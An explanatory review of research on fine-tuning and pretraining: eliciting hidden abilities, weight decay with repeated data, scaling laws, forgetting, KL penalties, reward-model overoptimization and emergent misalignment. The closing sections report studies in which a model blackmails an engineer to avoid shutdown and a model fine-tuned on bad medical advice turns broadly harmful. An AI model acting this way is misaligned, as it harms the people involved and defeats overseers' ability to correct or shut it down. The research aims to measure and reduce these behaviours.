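Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to study *fine-tuning*, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. Fine-tuning may *teach* a model a new ability or *elicit* one that it already has but doesn't show. The difference matters for safety testing, because someone with little data and computing power might bring out a hidden ability. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two cases, since a model may score equally badly before fine-tuning in both.

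Eliciting an ability should take few bits. If a model already has 16 equally plausible ways to respond to a task, picking out the right one takes 4 bits. The first few examples supply most of these bits, so EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows.

Teaching an ability should take more examples, especially if the ability has several parts. Suppose a task involves 100 equally common concepts and the model has to see an example of each. On average this takes about 520 random examples, because towards the end most examples repeat concepts the model has already seen. Until then, test loss stays high on the missing concepts. EDL per example may therefore rise at first and fall only once the model has covered most of the concepts.

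Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights that fit these predictions, but leave the details to a companion paper. In one experiment, they taught models multiplication in a different notation before fine-tuning them on the target task. This reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. When they fine-tuned models by training only a small number of weights, performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight if the ability was already present, and above 1 bit if it was new.

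The shape of the curve can be misleading if the model also has to learn an answer format. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which lowers the loss without improving its answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. A low EDL is also ambiguous, because learning a new skill with a simple rule may take no more bits than bringing out one the model already has. The multiplication experiment is stronger evidence than a low EDL alone, since the researchers already knew which models had learned the skill.

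## When does a penalty improve language model pretraining?

Developers usually pretrain language models with weight decay, often at λ = 0.1 because earlier models used that value. How much the penalty reduces overfitting depends mainly on whether the model trains on the same text more than once. If all the text is new, there is very little overfitting to prevent, and a strong penalty raises the test loss. When text is scarce and has to be repeated, a penalty many times stronger than usual can lower the test loss substantially.

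### One pass over fresh text

When a model is trained on each passage only once, it is always predicting new text, as in the prequential code, so training loss and test loss fall together. This holds only approximately for real corpora, because they contain some duplicates and developers often repeat their best sources on purpose.

Weight decay still affects training, but in a different way. Most of the models in this section use an optimiser called AdamW. If g is the gradient of the loss for a weight w, each step makes three updates:

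m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η( m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λw )

m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, m̂ and v̂ are those averages corrected for starting at zero, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Dividing by √v̂ makes most steps about the same size whatever the scale of the gradient. The λw term shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ.

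Loshchilov and Hutter introduced AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's division of the gradient by √v̂. If one adds ½λΣw² to the loss instead, Adam divides the decay by √v̂ too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW therefore doesn't exactly minimise the sum of the loss and a penalty, although it also pulls the weights towards zero.

According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), a weight whose updates are mostly noise settles at a typical size of √(η/(2λ)) under AdamW, while a weight without decay follows a random walk. Each step adds about η² to the weight's mean square, and decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ of it, so the mean square settles near η/(2λ). With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the typical size is 0.07, and each step changes the weight by about 1.4%. Without decay, the weight would reach about 0.32 after 100,000 steps, and each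 step would change it by 0.3%.

Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights before such a layer by ten leaves its output unchanged, so smaller weights don't make the function simpler. Training depends instead on the effective learning rate, which is how much each step changes the weights relative to their size. Weight decay stops the weights from growing and so keeps this rate from drifting downwards.

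### Running out of text

The amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining roughly quadruples each year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the test loss can go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text.

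At the usual weight decay of 0.1, more passes over the text (*epochs*) lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, which is 32 times the usual value, for the two largest models. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model, compared with a loss of 3.75 for the best model at the usual setting. Similarly, the best penalty removed the double-descent peak in ridge regression. But loss no longer fell steadily when every model used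 0.8, the best value for the smallest, so the penalty had to be matched to the model's size.

Kim and colleagues got further gains from *ensembling*, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the 3.43 limit for a single model. For large ensembles, the best members usually had half as much weight decay and twice as many epochs as the best single model, so each one overfitted more. They suggest that this may help the members learn different features of the data. Averaging also reduces variance, so the penalty doesn't need to reduce it as much.

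The table shows how many times more text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe with 200 million tokens | Saving in data |
|---|---|
| Best single model trained | 2.09× |
| Estimated limit for a single model | 2.29× |
| Best ensemble trained (five models of 1.4 billion parameters) | 3.75× |
| Estimated limit for ensembles | 5.17× |

The headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Stronger weight decay and the accompanying retuning account for a factor of about two. A small final model can still keep most of the benefit of ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

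Weight decay doesn't help in every kind of repeated training. When an existing 3-billion-parameter model was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeating the data and ensembling helped, but weight decay did not.

### A scaling law with an overfitting term

To predict when repetition will do harm, researchers have modified the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It estimates test loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

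test loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. In this law, a repeated token counts as much as a new one. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues changed the law so that each repeat of the data helps less than the one before. In their version repetition can stop helping but can never raise the loss, which doesn't fit the rising losses that Kim and colleagues found.

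Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla terms, counting repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a separate charge for overfitting:

P × R × N/U.

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and P is a constant fitted to the data. At the usual weight decay, P is about 0.023 nats. Among runs with more than one epoch, this law accounted for 95% of the variation in test loss, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's law.

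For a model with 1 billion parameters, four epochs over 5 billion unique tokens give R × N/U = 3/5, so the added loss is only 0.014 nats. This agrees with Muennighoff's finding that repeating data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data. For the same model and number of epochs with 250 million unique tokens, the added loss would be 0.28 nats.

Suppose a developer has 250 million unique tokens and enough computing power to train either a model with 280 million parameters for 12 epochs or one with 700 million for 5. The smaller model repeats the data 11 times, so its penalty is 11 × 280/250 × P = 12.3P. The larger model repeats it 4 times, so its penalty is 4 × 700/250 × P = 11.2P. Lovelace and colleagues trained both and measured their *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among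 25 equally likely tokens. The smaller model scored 25.31 and the larger one 22.90.

The charges differ by only 0.03 nats, so the other terms matter more. Their fitted constants give these values:

| Term, in nats | 280M parameters, 12 epochs | 700M parameters, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.838 | 1.838 |
| Model size, A/N^α | 0.634 | 0.482 |
| Training tokens, B/D^β | 0.442 | 0.642 |
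| Overfitting, simple form | 0.284 | 0.258 |
| **Predicted perplexity, simple form** | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Overfitting, fuller form | 0.277 | 0.174 |
| **Predicted perplexity, fuller form** | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| **Measured perplexity** | 25.31 | 22.90 |

The larger model gains 0.15 nats from its size but loses 0.20 because it trains on fewer tokens in total. With the small difference in overfitting included, the simple law wrongly predicts that the smaller model will do better.

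Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a fuller form with four constants, in which the overfitting term is P × R^1.675 × (N/U^0.64)^1.35, with a different value of P from the simple form. Going from 4 repeats to 11 multiplies this term by 5.4, compared with 2.75 in the simple form. The fuller form therefore predicts that the larger model loses 0.10 nats less to overfitting, which is enough to rank the two models correctly. The actual difference between them was still about twice what the fuller form predicts.

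However, the exact harm from later repeats is uncertain. On Muennighoff's published runs, the same four-constant law gave an exponent of 1.04 for R instead of 1.675, so the harm from repetition grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats.

Lovelace and colleagues made similar comparisons at two other budgets, and at both the configuration chosen with the fuller law did better than those chosen with the two older laws. With 500 million unique tokens and the largest budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs reached a perplexity of 17.73, while one with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs reached 20.44. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that advice to a base law that Muennighoff's team had fitted to other researchers' runs. When they refitted it to the team's own runs, it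 predicted that larger models trained for fewer epochs would do better.

### When strong weight decay starts to pay

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with λ = 1.0, which lowered P from 0.023 to 0.007 but raised the loss on fresh data. For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 5 billion fresh tokens, their fitted constants give a loss of 2.85 nats at λ = 0.1 and 2.99 at λ = 1.0. As in the shrinkage example with 400 observations, the penalty adds bias when there is little variance left to remove.

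The better setting therefore depends on how much the data is repeated. The next table applies the fuller law to a model with 250 million parameters and 250 million unique tokens. The second column shows how much strong decay would add to the loss if every token were fresh, and the third shows how much strong decay reduces the overfitting term.

| Epochs | Added loss (nats) | Overfitting removed (nats) | Better λ |
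|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

Both columns grow with training, but the overfitting grows faster, and the settings cross at about nine epochs. A builder with more computing power can also spend it on a larger model, so Lovelace and colleagues compared the best combination of size and epochs for each λ. With 250 million unique tokens, they predicted that strong decay would overtake the usual setting at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. (Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.)

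New training runs supported this. At 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, perplexity was 23.38 with the usual weight decay (λ = 0.1) and 22.93 with strong decay, though the usual decay did very slightly better on a set of 19 other language tasks. At 10¹⁹ operations, perplexity was 23.13 with the usual decay and 20.34 with strong decay. Tripling the computing power barely improved perplexity at λ = 0.1 because the extra capacity mostly led to overfitting.

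### Replications and larger runs

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the same large benefit from strong decay. They trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. Its loss was 3.88 at the usual setting and 3.42 after they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and epochs. Tuning also removed the apparent advantage, when data is scarce, of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words. A diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 at the usual decay, and strong decay lowered it to 3.48, about level with the tuned ordinary model.

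Random masking still helped when added to strong weight decay. When Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary models to predict the next token from partly masked text, the loss of their 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested the overfitting term in models trained without weight decay. The extra loss relative to fresh data grew as (R × N/U)^1.07, almost exactly the simple form that Lovelace and colleagues proposed. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on general web text stayed near 4.

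They also tested a more common case, where only part of the text repeats. With 20 training tokens per parameter, drawing half of them from a subset that appeared eight times raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.03 bits per byte of text. When the subset appeared only twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading the generalisation gap can be. They replayed each portion of the data several times in a row instead of returning to it once per epoch. The gap in loss between new text and text the model had already trained on nearly disappeared, but the loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

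Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept Muennighoff's assumption that repeating text can't do harm, but let the value of repeats depend on the model's size and the amount of unique text. Their law fits runs in which they searched over weight decays from 0.1 to 1.6, and this tuning may explain why they could leave out an overfitting term. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, Muennighoff's law accounted for 58% of the variation among repeated runs at a weight decay of 0.1, but 95% at 1.0.

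Min (2026) provides the clearest qualification in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, which covers models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained mostly on 1 billion unique tokens. Min also tuned the *batch size*, the number of text sequences used for each update. For the largest model, reducing it from 512 to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Tuning the weight decay was important at a batch size of 512, but at 64, the value that was best after one epoch, 0.3, remained best throughout.

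Small batches give noisier gradients, and Min suggests that this noise acts as a regulariser. If so, the training procedure partly regularises the model, as an explicit penalty would, which is what supporters of implicit bias would expect. But this can't fully explain the difference from Kim and colleagues' result, because they also used a batch size of 64. Their model with 300 million parameters had the same ratio of parameters to unique tokens as Min's largest model, and its best decay was 1.6. One difference is that Min reshuffled the text between epochs, while Kim and colleagues kept the order fixed. In Min's own comparison, reshuffling lowered the best loss from 3.011 to 2.977.

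The choice of which weights to decay also changes when data is repeated. To keep single-pass training stable, some developers don't decay the *embedding table*, which turns each token into a list of numbers. With repeated data, Min found that also decaying the embeddings lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.951. Using one table for both input and output lowered it further, to 2.946.

### Setting the weight decay

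For a single pass over mostly fresh text, a builder can start at 0.1 and treat weight decay as part of tuning the optimiser, though plans for later fine-tuning may favour a higher value. When the text repeats, the choice depends on the amount of unique text and the computing budget. Lovelace and colleagues estimated the number of operations above which each stronger setting becomes the best of the four they tested:

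| Unique tokens | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 200 million | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 400 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | not reached |

Someone with 200 million unique tokens and a budget of 10¹⁹ operations would therefore start at λ = 1.0. Kim and colleagues' tuned weight decay values follow the same pattern, rising with model size and falling as unique text increases. When model size and unique text grew in proportion, the best weight decay stayed at about 0.8 and the best number of epochs at about 16. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports a related result from linear regression theory and language model experiments.

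These values of λ don't transfer directly between training set-ups, because AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Lovelace and colleagues used λ = 1.0 with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which removed at most 0.02% of each weight per step. Kim and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter model with a similar λ of 1.6 but a peak rate of 0.003, which removed up to 0.48%. This is 24 times as much decay per step, but about six times as much per token, because Kim's batches contained four times as many tokens.

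The table is therefore only a starting point. A builder still has to tune λ together with the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, using text held out from training. The builder should also compare finished runs, because in Kim's experiments models with strong decay were behind for much of training and overtook the others only near the end.

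## Does a closer fit to one task harm performance on others?

Loss on held-out text measures how well a language model predicts more text of that kind. But developers nearly always train a model further before anyone uses it, so a lower pretraining loss is only useful if the advantage survives this training. This training can also damage abilities the model already had.

### The best weight decay for the finished model

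Han and colleagues found that the weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best one for fine-tuning. The table gives both weight decays for each of their five groups of models, with the best one for fine-tuning based on the fine-tuned models' average results on reasoning tasks.

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
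|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two values agreed only for the largest model. In the last row, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased pretraining loss by only 0.012 nats. Even λ = 1.0, which increased it by 0.098 nats, gave clearly better results after fine-tuning than λ = 0.1. Overall, models with lower pretraining loss still tended to do better later, so the loss is a useful but imperfect guide.

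Han and colleagues propose three explanations. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal activity. The matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to had a lower rank, by about half at λ = 1.0 in one model, and the generalisation gap was smaller. All three changed together with λ, so the experiments can't show which matters. The first explanation also doesn't hold for every penalty, since the one in Kornblith's image classifiers had the opposite effect. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the benefit extends to much larger models, and whether plasticity can be measured without fine-tuning many copies.

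### When more pretraining makes the finished model worse

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, later copies performed better, up to the last one at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one from 1.5 trillion. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They didn't see it in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

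They then pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the models improved faster than they became fragile, but eventually fragility outpaced improvement and the loss after adding noise began to rise. With more noise, this rise began earlier in pretraining.

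Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage. At the end of pretraining the loss is nearly flat in every direction, so for a small change Δ in the weights,

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × |Δ|² × curvature in the direction of Δ.

A model is *sharp* if its pretraining loss has high curvature. Suppose one model has a pretraining loss of 3.45 and a curvature of 8, and a longer-trained one has a loss of 3.40 and a curvature of 20. If fine-tuning moves the weights of both by a distance of 0.1, their losses rise to 3.49 and 3.50, so the longer-trained model becomes slightly worse. If fine-tuning moves them by 0.05, the losses rise to 3.46 and 3.425, and the longer-trained model is still better.

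The learning rate helps determine how sharp a model becomes. If the loss along some direction is ½κw², each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηκ), where η is the learning rate. When κ is greater than 2/η, the size of w grows at every step, so the weights can't settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp regions. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which allows the model to settle in sharper ones. The exact threshold doesn't apply to language models, which are trained with other optimisers and noisy gradients.

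Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for this effect in published models by measuring sharpness, which is how much random noise in the weights changes a model's predictions. In two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, which was most of pretraining, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the damage from later fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, not the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. In Springer's small models, longer training increased fragility even though the rate fell to zero in every run. But a longer run also spends more steps at a low rate, so this result doesn't separate the two causes.

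Watts and colleagues changed the sharpness directly with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights rather than the loss at those weights. This objective is the sum of two terms, the ordinary loss and a sharpness penalty equal to the most the loss can rise within that distance. Sharpness is also related to description length, because weights that tolerate small errors take fewer bits to send.

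Fine-tuning a model with 60 million weights on computer code raised its pretraining loss by 0.5 without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and by 0.1 with it, in runs that learned the code equally well. SAM also helped when the models started with the same pretraining loss, so it wasn't just acting like a shorter training run. A higher peak learning rate or a shorter period of learning-rate decay helped too, even where it raised the pretraining loss before fine-tuning. For one set of models, decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period tested, was best for fine-tuning.

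They also applied SAM to the published OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, for a final 50 billion tokens of pretraining. The SAM version scored slightly lower than the ordinary version on general benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). But it lost 31% less performance when they fine-tuned it on one set of mathematical problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. Fine-tuning on a collection of texts about music showed no such gain, and they don't know why. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, the SAM version lost 40% less performance.

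*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests leaving out learning rate decay altogether, using models with 1 billion weights trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Overtraining can also limit how much a model gains from a second round of pretraining. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that enlarging an existing model and continuing its training works better than training a new model from scratch when the new training is short, but the gains level off and the new model eventually overtakes it.

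### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers often fine-tune with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common objective adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. The aim is to maximise

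average reward − β_KL × KL(π‖π₀).

This objective also has two terms. A model's complexity is now its distance from the starting model, and a larger β_KL strengthens the penalty, as a larger λ does.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π. Written out, the objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − β_KL Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

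R(y) − β_KL (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β_KL) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Dividing the objective by −β_KL turns it into Hinton and van Camp's free energy, with −R/β_KL as the misfit. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists already knew this solution, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

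Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first earns no reward, and the second earns a reward of 1. The odds of the rewarded answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^(1/β_KL).

| β_KL | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
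| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β_KL = 1, the model still gives the unrewarded answer most of the time. A weaker penalty lets it learn the task but moves it much further from where it started. The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities, and that an answer with a starting probability of zero never appears.

### What predicts forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate answers that someone else supplies. They trained dozens of copies of a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, as well as a robot controller, and tested each on unrelated tasks. At the same performance on the new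 task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less, even though their objective had no KL penalty.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured only on prompts from the new task. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. The measure that gave more importance to weights that mattered for the old task, much as Watts's formula does, accounted for 58%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimates the damage from larger ones.

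In the image network's task, two models can be equally accurate but differ in how far they have moved from the starting model. The network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose the image is even and the network starts with a probability of 0.3 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.6 for odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so in the ideal case it removes the odd ones and keeps the ratio of "4" to "8", ending at 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the start is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on labels that are always "8" also produces a network that is always right, but its KL divergence from the start is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

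Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when every answer is either right or wrong, keeping only a model's correct answers gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are always correct. Under further assumptions, which real networks may not satisfy, repeated steps of reinforcement learning also end at the closest solution. Reinforcement learning therefore has an implicit bias towards small changes, much as gradient descent is biased towards small weights in linear regression.

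Two further experiments support this explanation. Training a model on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while a method that trained on both good and bad answers written by others caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. In the image network, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels to keep the KL divergence as small as possible. The training answers therefore matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a change on the new task disturbs old ones, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

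*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, in a simplified model with bell curves, supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning did better when it had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model's situation.

Much of the damage may come from a small part of the training text. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined tokens where the model confidently predicted one continuation but the supplied answer contained another. Such tokens were common in supervised data but not in text the model had produced itself. Excluding them from the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested.

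A closer fit to the new task does not always do more harm. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights with different learning rates. At the same training loss, those trained with lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions, almost until the model had memorised them, gave better reasoning and less forgetting than training on more solutions. Perhaps the repetition brought out abilities the model already had, which may require less change than learning new ones.

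### Fitting the reward too closely

A KL penalty also protects against errors in the reward. Developers usually can't ask people to judge every answer, so they train a *reward model* to predict people's preferences and use its scores instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model optimises such a score too far. They let a separate "gold" reward model stand in for people, and trained the reward model on its judgements. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

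gold score = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score is back to its starting value at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak.

This resembles ordinary overfitting, with the reward model's score in place of training loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found nearly the same curve for methods that have no separate reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. It also found that smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A strong KL penalty can therefore make a model more likely to use a shortcut, if the shortcut increases reward with little change to the model.

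*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model should move given the number of human comparisons used to train its reward. The 2022 law includes that number only implicitly, in its constants. A reward based on fewer comparisons is less accurate, so the best KL budget has to depend on how many there are. The best λ in ridge regression depends on the amount of data for a similar reason.

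### When the broad solution is easier to learn

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area can also make it give harmful answers in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general questions.

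A model that gives bad advice only about medicine fits the same examples, but was hard to train. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became broadly harmful when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither behaviour well. The researchers succeeded with a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other subjects close to the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general test questions. If the penalty was too weak, a model could pass the general test and still become broadly harmful when the researchers scaled up the change to its weights.

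They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each change to the weights to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical examples. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and did so with a smaller change.
- **Stability.** They mixed each change with a random one at right angles to it, keeping the total size the same. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
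- **Further training.** When they removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical examples, the narrow model became broadly harmful.

In the discussion of these results, one of the researchers suggests why the broad solution might fit even the medical examples better. A narrow model has to detect that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and log-loss penalises rare mistakes heavily. Suppose the broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats. If the narrow model gives it 0.92 in 98% of cases but 0.001 in the other 2%, its average loss is 0.22 nats. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation.

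Which solution is simpler depends on the measure. The broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights, so a penalty on the size of that change would favour it. But it has about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions, so a penalty on KL divergence would favour the narrow solution. This is the clearest case in which the solution that is simpler by a common measure generalises in an unwanted way. Bennett's preference for the least specific rule would also favour the broad solution, because "give harmful advice" is less specific than "give harmful advice about medicine."

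Adjusting the training procedure doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data, and none improved behaviour in other areas while keeping training loss similar or lower. However, the effect may be less robust than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to details of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the harm almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths equalised, models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

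### When training on the test case is too narrow

Good behaviour learned in training can instead generalise too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

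Shenfeld's result suggests that this is because the training responses were of the kind the model already gave, with the bad ones removed. If a model behaves well 78% of the time, keeping only its good responses moves it by log(1/0.78), or 0.25 nats. A shift this small does little to disturb the model's other abilities, but it also means the model learns little from the training.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate on the test to about 3%, and a larger data set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

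A model trained on only 3 million tokens of different data did as well on the test and better on the audits. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. The quality of the explanations also mattered. When the researchers left out a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate on the original test was 19% instead of about 1%.

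A list of good actions fits many rules, including one that applies only to situations like the test. Explanations exclude more of these rules, which may be why they helped, though Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and even the audits cover a limited set of situations.

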